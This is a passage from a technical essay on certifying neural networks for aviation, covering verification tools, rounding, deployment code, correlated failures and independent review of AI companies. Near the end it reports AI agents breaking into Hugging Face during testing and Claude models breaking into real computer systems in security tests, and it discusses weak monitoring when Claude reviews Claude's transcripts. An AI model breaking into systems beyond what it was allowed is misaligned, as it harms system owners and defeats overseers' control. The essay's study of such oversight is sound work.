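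Memory would matter more for the real systems. The simplified horizontal system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots, about five times as fast. Covering the full range would take about 1.2 billion grid points for each network, instead of 53,792. The team acknowledges that a production version would be considerably larger. Nobody has shown how many of those points a network would get right.

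The guarantee also applies only at the grid points. Real angles and distances fall between them, so the Safety Net rounds each input to the nearest grid point. The angles in the horizontal grid are 9 degrees apart, so the system can misplace an intruder by up to 4.5 degrees, or nearly 800 feet to one side at a distance of 10,000 feet. The original tables instead blend the values of neighbouring points. An earlier, 2021 version of the method covered the space between points. It divided a reduced range of situations into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Boxes that failed the check went into the lookup table. The network agreed with the table in about 95 per cent of cases, but the check covered only one value of the time to closest approach and one pair of speeds.

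Christensen and colleagues write both that EASA's guidelines require correct outputs at every grid point and that Safety Nets exceed EASA's requirements. The EASA objectives they quote support only the second claim. Those objectives require measurable limits on generalisation error, verification against the requirements, and evidence of stability and robustness, but they don't require a correct answer to every input.

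Even so, a Safety Net serves the purpose of structural coverage unusually well. Once developers have checked every input the system can receive, they will have found any hidden equivalent of the `bench_mode` line.

### Pictures and sentences

This success depends on the table, and engineers have no such reference for the "No Entry" sign detector. The same problem arises with "every picture of a runway". A pilot understands the phrase, but a verification tool requires a mathematical description of the pictures.

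One way round this is to have a second network generate the images. The competition included a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, joined to a network that generates taxiway images from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. Having only four inputs makes the problem small. Nine tools answered all 60 questions about whether the controller stays close to a simple formula, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. But these proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce, so they don't cover red lights reflected in wet tarmac, for example, if it never produces them.

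The gap is even wider for language. The sentence classifier in the competition has only 4,000 weights. It sorts sentences, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot, after a separate language model has turned each sentence into a list of numbers. The proofs start from those numbers, so they can't rule out an error in the language model.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, a study from September 2026, applied a related method to the whole of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. The researchers asked whether very small changes to the numbers that represent a text could change the model's next word or part of a word. For changes of up to 0.002, they certified 20 of 50 samples. They had to double their calculated error margins because smaller margins had produced some false certificates. Because they chose this safety factor by experiment,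 the result is closer to a measurement than a proof. Even a perfect proof would show only that the next word stays the same, not that it is a good one.

### Robustness around one picture

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness, which avoids the need for a full specification. The developer takes one correctly labelled image x₀ and asks the tool to prove:

for every image x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε, the network gives the same label

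The proof can cover far more images than any test could run. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can stay the same or rise or fall by one step on a scale of 256, there are about 10 to the power of 1,465 versions. The only assumption is that such small changes don't alter what the picture shows.

To a person, however, all of these versions look the same. Dusk can darken every pixel by dozens of steps, and a wet lens can move the edges of a sign, so the proof doesn't cover either change. Another group of competition questions concerned camera movement, which sounds closer to real conditions, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A robustness proof also doesn't show that the label is correct. If the network misreads a half-hidden sign, it may misread every slightly altered version too, and the tool would confirm that the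 answer is stable.

A new photograph from the aircraft's camera will almost never fall within the range that a developer's proofs already cover. Developers can report the share of test images that have a proof, but applying that share to new images is a statistical claim, which needs the same large and representative samples as any other test.

The share of test inputs for which a tool can prove robustness is often low. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that researchers had trained specifically to make proofs easier, on small photographs in ten classes. When no pixel could change by more than 2 steps out of 255, one network classified 84 per cent of the test images correctly, and 66 per cent were both classified correctly and proved robust. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps classified 57 per cent correctly, and 35 per cent were also proved robust.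 Developers may have to give up some accuracy to get robustness that a tool can prove. Across six such networks, about 5 per cent of 60,000 proof attempts were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

### Rounding errors and faulty provers

Verification tools usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Suppose a network adds 100,000,000 to its input, passes the sum through a ReLU unit and then subtracts 100,000,000. In exact arithmetic, an input between 0 and 1 comes out unchanged, and a tool could prove that it does. A computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers outputs 0 every time, because near 100,000,000 it can represent only every eighth whole number. Real weights are seldom this extreme, but a small rounding error can still change the result when two advisories score almost equally.

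Verification tools also use rounded arithmetic. Katz and colleagues chose it for Reluplex because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and reset the calculation if the error grew too large, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee correct results. Under DO-333, their proofs about ACAS Xu would therefore need further support.

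Rounding also caused trouble in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so the judges could have to count both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the conditions exactly on one fixed version of the software before it can overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues note that this rule still can't settle the closest cases for every computer.

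Developers can allow for rounding by proving a property with a margin larger than the worst possible rounding error. The makers of PyRAT, which came third, say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. With Safety Nets, developers have a simpler option: they can repeat the check of all grid points on the flight computer itself. At the speed of the team's workstation, this would take about half an hour for the vertical system. Otherwise, a correct proof does not establish that the network behaves the same on flight hardware.

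The tools can also contain ordinary bugs. Eight of the thirteen entries, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute programming error. False proofs are harder to notice than false counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. In the transformer test, ACT, the tool that finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than the winner. These proofs may be correct, but the organisers can expose a false one only if somebody finds a counterexample. The people who set the questions had already removed those for which a standard attack found one.

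Ladner and colleagues therefore want tools eventually to write out each proof in a form that a separate program can check. A developer would then need to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the tool, and it would matter less who wrote the tool. Over two months, an AI coding system produced most of Vibecheck, which came second and gave no wrong answers in the main part of the competition.

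## Restricted languages and faithful deployment

A proof about a network is of little use if the program on the aircraft computes something else. Developers train networks with large software packages such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. *NeuroCodeBench* (2023), a set of test problems for verification tools, excludes these packages because their opaque mixture of languages makes them hard to verify automatically. It instead uses plain C code generated from the trained network, as do aviation researchers.

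### The ten rules applied to a network

One layer of a ReLU network takes only a few lines of C. This is the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, which has 5 inputs and 50 units:

```
for (i = 0; i < 50; i++) {
    sum = bias[i];
    for (j = 0; j < 5; j++)
        sum += weight[i][j] * in[j];
    out[i] = (sum > 0) ? sum : 0;
}
```

De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022), in *ACETONE*, describe a program that writes such code automatically. They work at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, the University of Toulouse and Airbus. ACETONE handles feed-forward networks, in which data pass through the layers once and never loop back. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, extended it to processors with several cores and published an outline of the code it produces. The table checks that outline against the ten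 rules that Holzmann proposed in 2006:

| Rule | Network code from ACETONE |
|---|---|
| 1. Simple control flow, no recursion | Passes: the layers run in a fixed order |
| 2. A fixed bound on every loop | Passes on one core, fails on several |
| 3. No memory requests after startup | Passes: the layer sizes never change |
| 4. No function longer than about 60 lines | Likely to fail for deep networks, because all the layers go into one function |
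| 5. Two built-in checks per function, on average | Programmers must add them |
| 6. Data visible only where needed | Easy to meet |
| 7. Functions check their inputs and each other's results | Programmers must add range checks |
| 8. Little use of the C preprocessor | Easy to meet |
| 9. At most one level of pointers | Fails: the inputs and outputs use two levels |
| 10. No warnings from compilers or analysers | Realistic for code this simple |

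The network satisfies the first three rules almost automatically, at least on one core. These rules make it possible to prove limits on time and memory. Most of the failures are easy to repair. A programmer can split the long function and pass the data as a single flat array.

The loops in the multi-core version are more awkward, because one core waits for another to set a flag and will wait forever if the other core has stopped. Holzmann's general remedy is to give such a loop an explicit limit and return an error when the loop reaches it.

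The results in the table would be the same if the weights were random numbers. Changing the bias in the gear-warning unit changes when the alarm sounds, but the C code, the memory it needs and its running time stay the same. A tool that analyses an ordinary program's code is analysing the program's behaviour, whereas a network's code is a routine for multiplying and adding. Analysing that routine can't show whether the network recognises a sign, but it is still worth doing because a network that overruns its memory could crash the flight computer, however accurate the network is.

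### What "the same model" means

Developers measure a network's accuracy in the training software, so they need to know that the version on the aircraft is the same network. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, list what an engineer has to specify to reproduce a model, in four levels of increasing detail:

| Level | What it fixes | What can go wrong without it |
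|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mathematical formula | The two versions compute different functions |
| 1 | The number format | In 8-bit integers, 127 + 1 is out of range |
| 2 | The order of every operation | Rounding differs, because computer addition depends on the order |
| 3 | The processor instructions and rounding rules | A compiler picks an instruction that rounds differently |

In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, as in the earlier rounding example, but 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1.

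Two models that match at level 3 give identical outputs, down to the last bit. Valot and colleagues consider this hard to achieve and propose a looser definition, under which the flight version preserves the model's semantics if it still meets every accuracy requirement that the trained version met. For example, suppose the average error must not exceed 0.07 and the trained model's average error is 0.053. If the flight version's output never differs from the trained model's by more than 0.017, its average error can't exceed 0.053 + 0.017 = 0.07. An engineer can check the difference by running both versions on the same inputs, without knowing the right answers.

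They tried this on a network that estimates an aircraft's weight for helicopter avionics. After calculating a margin for each of eight accuracy measures, they used the strictest, 0.008. It came from R², the share of the variation in the true weights that the model explains. They then compared several versions with the trained model on 4,288 samples:

| Number format | Computer | Largest difference | Below 0.008? |
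|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Flight processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | Server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | Server | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | Server | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 (32-bit floating point cut to 16 bits) | Server | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | Server | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | Server | 0.03 | No |

A second network, which estimates mechanical loads, also differed by at most 0.0000007 on the flight processor, whether ACETONE or another generator wrote the code.

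The margin of 0.008 is too large, however. The formula behind it uses the trained model's average signed error, which is only 0.017 because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. But rounding could push the overestimates up and the underestimates down, and then nothing would cancel. Using the average absolute error of 0.053 instead gives a margin of about 0.003. The flight processor's result is still thousands of times smaller than that, but the 16-bit floating-point version has no room to spare.

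The comparison also covers only the samples, and an unusual input might produce a larger difference. Valot and colleagues leave a proof for all inputs to future work.

### Identical to the last bit

A year later, in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) did require identical outputs. They built a newer version of the weight estimator in nine ways, using two avionics processors, three compilers and several settings. Eight matched the trained model exactly on every input in the test set. Four of those eight use 16-bit integers, so they were presumably compared with a 16-bit version of the trained model.

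The ninth build differed because its compiler used an instruction called fused multiply-add, which multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and computes 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2. If it rounds the product, 1.21, to 1.2 before subtracting, the answer is 0. The fused instruction keeps the 1.21 and gives 0.01, which is more accurate. A strict compiler setting turned the instruction off, and the outputs matched again.

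The exact match let the team apply the accuracy measured on the trained model directly to the flight version. An exact match seems to be a realistic goal for a small network on an ordinary processor, although Valot and colleagues tried to avoid it in 2025.

### A restricted format for models

A code generator can reproduce a model faithfully only if the model's description is unambiguous. Many developers describe their models in ONNX, a file format for moving networks between programs. ONNX defines 193 operators, which are building blocks such as matrix multiplication, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025). Valot, Fabre and colleagues found that some of the definitions omit critical details, and that ONNX doesn't specify what happens when a result is too large for its number format. The code generators they considered didn't support the weight estimator's main operator, so the researchers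 rebuilt that model by hand in a conventional avionics design tool.

An industry and university group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is defining a restricted version of ONNX for safety-critical systems, which makes it the closest equivalent of MISRA C for neural networks. According to Jenn's *SONNX*, the aim is to meet safety-critical requirements without diverging from the ONNX standard. The members include Airbus, Thales and ONERA. Critical Software, another member, explains the method in *Dependable AI*. The group defines each operator twice, once mathematically and once in terms of the implementation, then proves that the second definition agrees with the first. C code extracted from the second definition can then serve as a reference for testing faster versions.

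Valot, Mechouche and colleagues have two objections to SONNX, although Valot also helped to write a SONNX paper. They think the format lacks broad adoption, and that fixing each algorithm rigidly rules out optimisations for particular hardware. The second objection applies to language subsets in general, which give up some freedom and speed to make code easier to check. The SONNX definitions also cover only what each operator computes, so a network that misses every sign at night could be written entirely in approved operators.

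### Execution time

Flight software has to finish on time even in the worst case. An ordinary program may take longer on some inputs than others, so engineers have to find its slowest path. A feed-forward network does almost the same arithmetic for every input, and Valot, Mechouche and colleagues found no source of timing variation in their model's code. They allowed the model one millisecond and reported that timing was not a problem. However, they measured the running time rather than calculating a worst case, which would have to allow for delays in fetching data from memory.

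Aït-Aïssa and colleagues calculated the worst-case running time of an image network based on the GoogLeNet design. It was 29 billion processor cycles on one core, or 29 seconds per image at a billion cycles a second. Spreading the work over four cores lowered it by only 8 per cent, because two early layers that had to run in sequence accounted for most of the time. For the part that could run in parallel, the worst case fell by 46 per cent.

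The team calculated these limits for a different processor because the analysis tool didn't support the one used in the experiments. They also assumed a safety margin for the delays that cores cause each other when they share memory, rather than studying those delays in detail. When they ran the code, the parallel part became 31 per cent faster rather than 46.

Improving the code can help more than adding processor cores. In *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems* (2023), De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues rearranged the arithmetic to suit the processor's fast memory, which cut the measured running time by 98 per cent on average.

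### The trouble with graphics processors

Large networks usually run on graphics processors, which do thousands of calculations at once. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues write that aviation is still moving from single-core to multicore processors and isn't ready for dedicated accelerators.

Engineers can't find out exactly what such a chip computes. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the matrix multiplication units in Nvidia's chips round numbers in ways that are officially undocumented and differ between generations. The supplier's software also chooses a different order of additions for each chip. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) found only one project that had openly published formal descriptions of machine learning accelerators, covering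 three designs.

Cooper and colleagues avoided the undocumented units and fixed the order of every addition. In seven test cases, the main matrix calculations then gave identical bits on three generations of Nvidia chips. With an earlier method, which used more precise numbers but left the order to the supplier's software, none of the seven cases matched on all three. The new method was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the earlier one. But the guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the network, and matching results don't put a limit on running time.

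### Whether a trained network is deterministic

A frozen neural network is a fixed formula, so if the arithmetic is fixed too, the same input always gives the same output. People often say that neural networks can't be certified because they are non-deterministic, but that objection doesn't apply then. The helicopter model also sets its internal memory to zero before each estimate, so earlier flights can't affect the answer.

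The impression of randomness comes largely from language models. Chatbots usually choose each token at random, favoring more probable ones. Developers can turn this sampling off and have the model always take the most probable token, but its answers may still vary. The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), explains that a server processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests changes how the software groups its additions. The resulting differences in rounding are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and all the later text depends on that token.

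Cooper and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by up to 9 per cent across 12 combinations of hardware and settings, with sampling off. In their own tests, one model's standard instructions included the date, so runs on either side of midnight received different inputs, and the resulting differences in output looked like a hardware fault.

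*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproducibility of large models is an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit. Most of the causes of irreproducible output don't arise for a sign detector that handles one image at a time on a fixed processor. Retraining changes the answers, but it produces a new model, which developers would have to test again.

Determinism makes failures repeatable, so engineers can investigate them, but it doesn't make them rarer. A deterministic network that misreads an image will misread it every time.

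### Restricting the model itself

Since a network's behaviour comes from its weights, a closer equivalent of a language subset would restrict the model as well as the code. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues partly did this for the weight estimator. Its main layer feeds its results back into itself 25 times, and with ordinary ReLU units the numbers could grow without limit. The team replaced these units with clamps, which keep each result between 0 and 1, and required the total size of the weights to stay below its value at the start of training. They could then calculate bounds on every intermediate result and show that none would overflow. The limit on the weights is meant to let developers retrain the model without changing the code.

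They acknowledge that clamps affect accuracy and may require further training, but they don't report accuracy before and after the change. The finished model's average error was 1.9 per cent of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, against a limit of 3 per cent, and it explained 84.9 per cent of the variation in weight. The 2025 version, which had more layers, explained 84.1 per cent on a different test set. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest a large loss of accuracy.

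Another possible restriction is monotonicity, which means that raising an input never lowers the output. Developers can guarantee it in a ReLU network by banning negative weights, since each unit's output then never falls when its inputs rise. But the ban can make the network less accurate. Suppose the right output equals x from x = 0 to x = 1, then stays at 1 until x = 2. An ordinary network can compute this exactly as max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), but the minus sign is a negative weight. Without negative weights, the slope can never decrease as x rises, so the output cannot level off at 1. The closest such a network can get is 0.25 + x/2, which is wrong by 0.25 at 0, 1 and 2. A single unit that clamps x between 0 and 1 computes the whole curve exactly and is still monotone, so the loss of accuracy depends on the design.

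Monotonicity is useful only if engineers know which way the output should move. The helicopter team saw no obvious formula linking the flight data to the weight, and a brighter pixel doesn't consistently make a "No Entry" sign more or less likely.

Developers can also limit how much the output can change when the input changes. If a detector reports a sign when its score is above 0.5, and the score can't change by more than twice as much as the input, then an input that scores 0.9 must change by at least 0.2 before the detector stops reporting the sign. Such stability can reduce accuracy on images. In the 2026 verification competition, the network trained to withstand larger changes was 57 per cent accurate, against 84 per cent for its counterpart. But those networks had no built-in limit, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much accuracy such a limit would sacrifice.

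Making a network smaller sometimes reduces its accuracy only slightly. The MLEAP team's clothing network lost two percentage points. Regulators also ban learning in operation, which doesn't reduce accuracy when the model is approved and ensures that the model that flies is the one that was tested, but the model can't adapt if conditions change.

Even together, these restrictions don't guarantee that a network is correct. The faulty two-neuron network is tiny and frozen, and its output always rises with x but never more than twice as fast. A programmer could implement it in C code that follows all ten rules, and it would still be wrong at x = 2.

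## Evidence on independent verification

The developers of the faulty two-neuron network might never test it at x = 2, because their own data gave them no reason to look beyond x = 1. Independent verification relies on somebody else thinking of that test. The evidence on how often this works comes partly from historical records and partly from researchers' measurements.

### NASA's record

NASA's verifiers have technical, managerial and financial independence from the developers. The case for independent checking predates their organisation. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, criticised much of the shuttle programme but praised the checking of its flight software. His *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986) describes a separate verification group that took an adversarial attitude to the developers and tested each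 release as a customer would. This testing had found unexpected errors only about six times in all the shuttle's programming. Some managers wanted to cut the expensive tests, but Feynman argued for keeping them.

In 1993 a National Research Council committee, chaired by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson, advised NASA to continue independent verification of the shuttle's software. NASA did not always apply this check where it mattered. It lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a ground program output thruster impulses in pound-force seconds, while the navigators expected newton-seconds, a unit smaller by a factor of about 4.45. The mishap investigation board wrote that it wasn't clear whether anyone had independently verified the ground software.

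Records like these show errors that verifiers caught after the developers had missed them, but an error that both groups missed stays unknown until it causes trouble. NASA has also never flown the same mission with and without independent verification. An experiment is needed to find out how often separate people miss the same error.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program took radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to be included in the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the outputs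 with those of a reference program.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

If an engineer picked three of the programs at random and let the majority decide, the published counts imply that at least two of the three would be wrong on about 37 tests in a million. That failure rate is 19 times lower than the average for a single program. But if the programs failed independently, the rate would be only about one in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

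Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in a setting where failures were common enough to count, and found that they did not. This undercut the plan of multiplying the failure rates of three programs to reach a combined rate of 10⁻⁹. Butler and Finelli also objected that nobody could check independence at a rate that low.

The experiment shows that engineers can't assume programs will fail independently just because the programmers never spoke to each other. It covered only one small program, so it can't show that independence always fails. The programmers were students, and 200 tests were arguably too few to screen their programs. Professional teams would probably make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could still be correlated, and multiplying failure rates requires independence.

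### Two detectors with 1 per cent error

*Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines why programs written by people who never met failed on the same inputs. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake. Others had made different mistakes that happened to cause failures on the same difficult inputs.

For example, if two "No Entry" sign detectors each miss 1 per cent of signs, each misses 100 out of 10,000. If their errors are independent, the second detector misses 1 per cent of the 100 signs the first missed, which is one sign.

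Now suppose 9,800 of the signs are easy and neither detector misses them. The other 200 appear at dusk through a wet lens, and each detector misses a random half of those. Each still misses 100 signs in 10,000, but about 50 of those will be the same signs, which is 50 times as many shared misses as before, even though nothing in either detector was copied from the other.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) put this into a formula in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Let θ(x) be the chance that a separately built version fails on input x, and let p be the average of θ over all inputs. Then:

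chance that two versions both fail = p² + Var(θ)

The variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs. In the example it is 0.0049, so the total is 0.0001 + 0.0049 = 0.005, or 50 signs in 10,000. A variance can't be negative, so two versions that come from the same kind of process can't do better than independent versions would.

Two systems can do better together if they tend to fail on different inputs. If the first uses a camera, a second that looks up the aircraft's position on an airport map could fail because the map is outdated, but a wet lens wouldn't affect it. An engineer may therefore gain more from a different method than from a second team working with the same camera.

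### How often models make the same mistake

Learned models have more in common than students who read the same specification, since many of them also learn from much the same data. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the effect on two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions:

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 71 | 349 |
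| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often. Surprisingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that holds generally, better models will fail less often, but a second model will catch a smaller share of the remaining failures.

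A buyer can't always tell from the company name whether two models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, but Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Some of this agreement may not reflect shared faults. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as making the same mistake, and wrong keys account for a growing share of the "errors" as models improve. Random guessing is also a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, which rises when an option is tempting. For each pair of models, it estimates from all the other models how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide.

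*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a study of legal questions, found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. If 15 models with independent errors were each right on 75 per cent of the questions, their majority would be right on about 98 per cent.

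Results from forecasting are similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. By the formula for clustered samples, three such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but the comparison may be unfair because that range comes from other research. Even perfect forecasters can have correlated errors, because two who both give a 70 per cent chance to something that doesn't happen will make identical errors.

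All these results concern language models, and sign detectors may differ. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) found that the errors of image networks overlapped less the more their training methods differed. Two networks that were each about 76.5 per cent accurate reached 83.4 per cent together. Developers can therefore gain some independence by varying training methods, but they have to measure how much.

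### What independence means for a learned model

An independent tester of ordinary software needs the requirements and the program. For a learned model, keeping the data separate matters most.

Suppose a test is strict enough that a network just short of the requirement has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the developers may submit 20 such networks, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The reviewers therefore have to keep the test images secret and count the attempts. After a failure, they should tell the developers which conditions caused errors, but not which images, and ideally collect a new set of images. Each new set for the sign detector would need at least 8,352 images to cover its 288 combinations of conditions. The reviewers should also use images from other airports, because a picture taken a second after a training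 image is nearly identical to it.

Labels need the same separation. Suppose the developers' labelling guide says to ignore any sign that is more than half hidden, and 5 per cent of signs are. If the network learns to ignore these signs and the same guide governs the test labels, the network will get a perfect score. Reviewers who label the images themselves from the system requirement will find that the network misses one sign in 20. A similar problem arose with the landing gear requirement, where "not down" could be read in two ways.

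A reviewer who only scores the model on a fixed set of images will also miss anything the set leaves out, so reviewers need to invent their own tests. This is far more effective with access to the weights, which lets them calculate which small changes to an image do the most harm, run a verification tool, or search for a patch that makes many different signs disappear. That search might find the saboteur's yellow stickers. Reviewers with the weights can also confirm that the file they tested is the one on the aircraft.

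For the largest models, reviewers may need to see unfinished versions as well. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes this case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The behaviour arose well before the model was finished, so Apollo argues that no test of the final version could have caught it.

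### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies have started to give outsiders this kind of access. The most detailed published results concern Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in eight numbered claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. The report includes a review of this argument by Claude, but the review isn't independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

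METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed the same argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Their main reason will no longer hold as the models become more capable. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

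An earlier review ended in much the same way. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a "no", and considered the survey weak evidence in any case. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. This is close to independent verification of flight software, because the reviewers checked the evidence as well as the conclusion and found a mistake that Anthropic had missed.

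Both companies have since let evaluators work inside their organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give details of two of the OpenAI pilots.

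| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say whether it finds them justified |
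| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays; Apollo may explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | On site for six weeks, to review OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman promised.

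Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose that this evidence had been removed. It also disagreed with Anthropic publicly in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

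Aircraft manufacturers also keep most of their certification evidence confidential, but this is easier to accept in aviation because the FAA can refuse to approve the aircraft. METR can't stop a model's release, so its influence depends largely on what it is allowed to publish.

### Measured against NASA's three kinds

These evaluators have reasonable technical independence, since they didn't build the models and can use their own methods. Their financial independence is mixed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies do supply access and free use of their models.

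Managerial independence is the weakest of the three. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The lack of authority seems more serious than the social ties. METR has criticised Anthropic in print, which is some evidence that friendships haven't silenced it. But a company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the arrangement, which a NASA project can't do to the agency's verifiers.

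A company or a regulator could fix these problems with contracts, budgets and law, as NASA did. None of the problems comes from using neural networks, so the organisational rule can be applied to learned models almost unchanged.

### Without a design to read

Deciding what to inspect is a harder problem for the reviewers. Someone checking the gear warning can read the code, find the `bench_mode` line and ask who wanted it. Reviewers can't do this with the weights of a large model, however freely the company shares them. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists can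 check the evaluators too.

In practice, much of that evidence is a record of what models did. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in 2026 and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. Having to prepare the material for outsiders exposed the gap before they had read any of it.

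Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Reviewing them at a minute each would take one person more than 70 working years, so Anthropic's use of a model is understandable. But Claude was checking the conduct of Claude models. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

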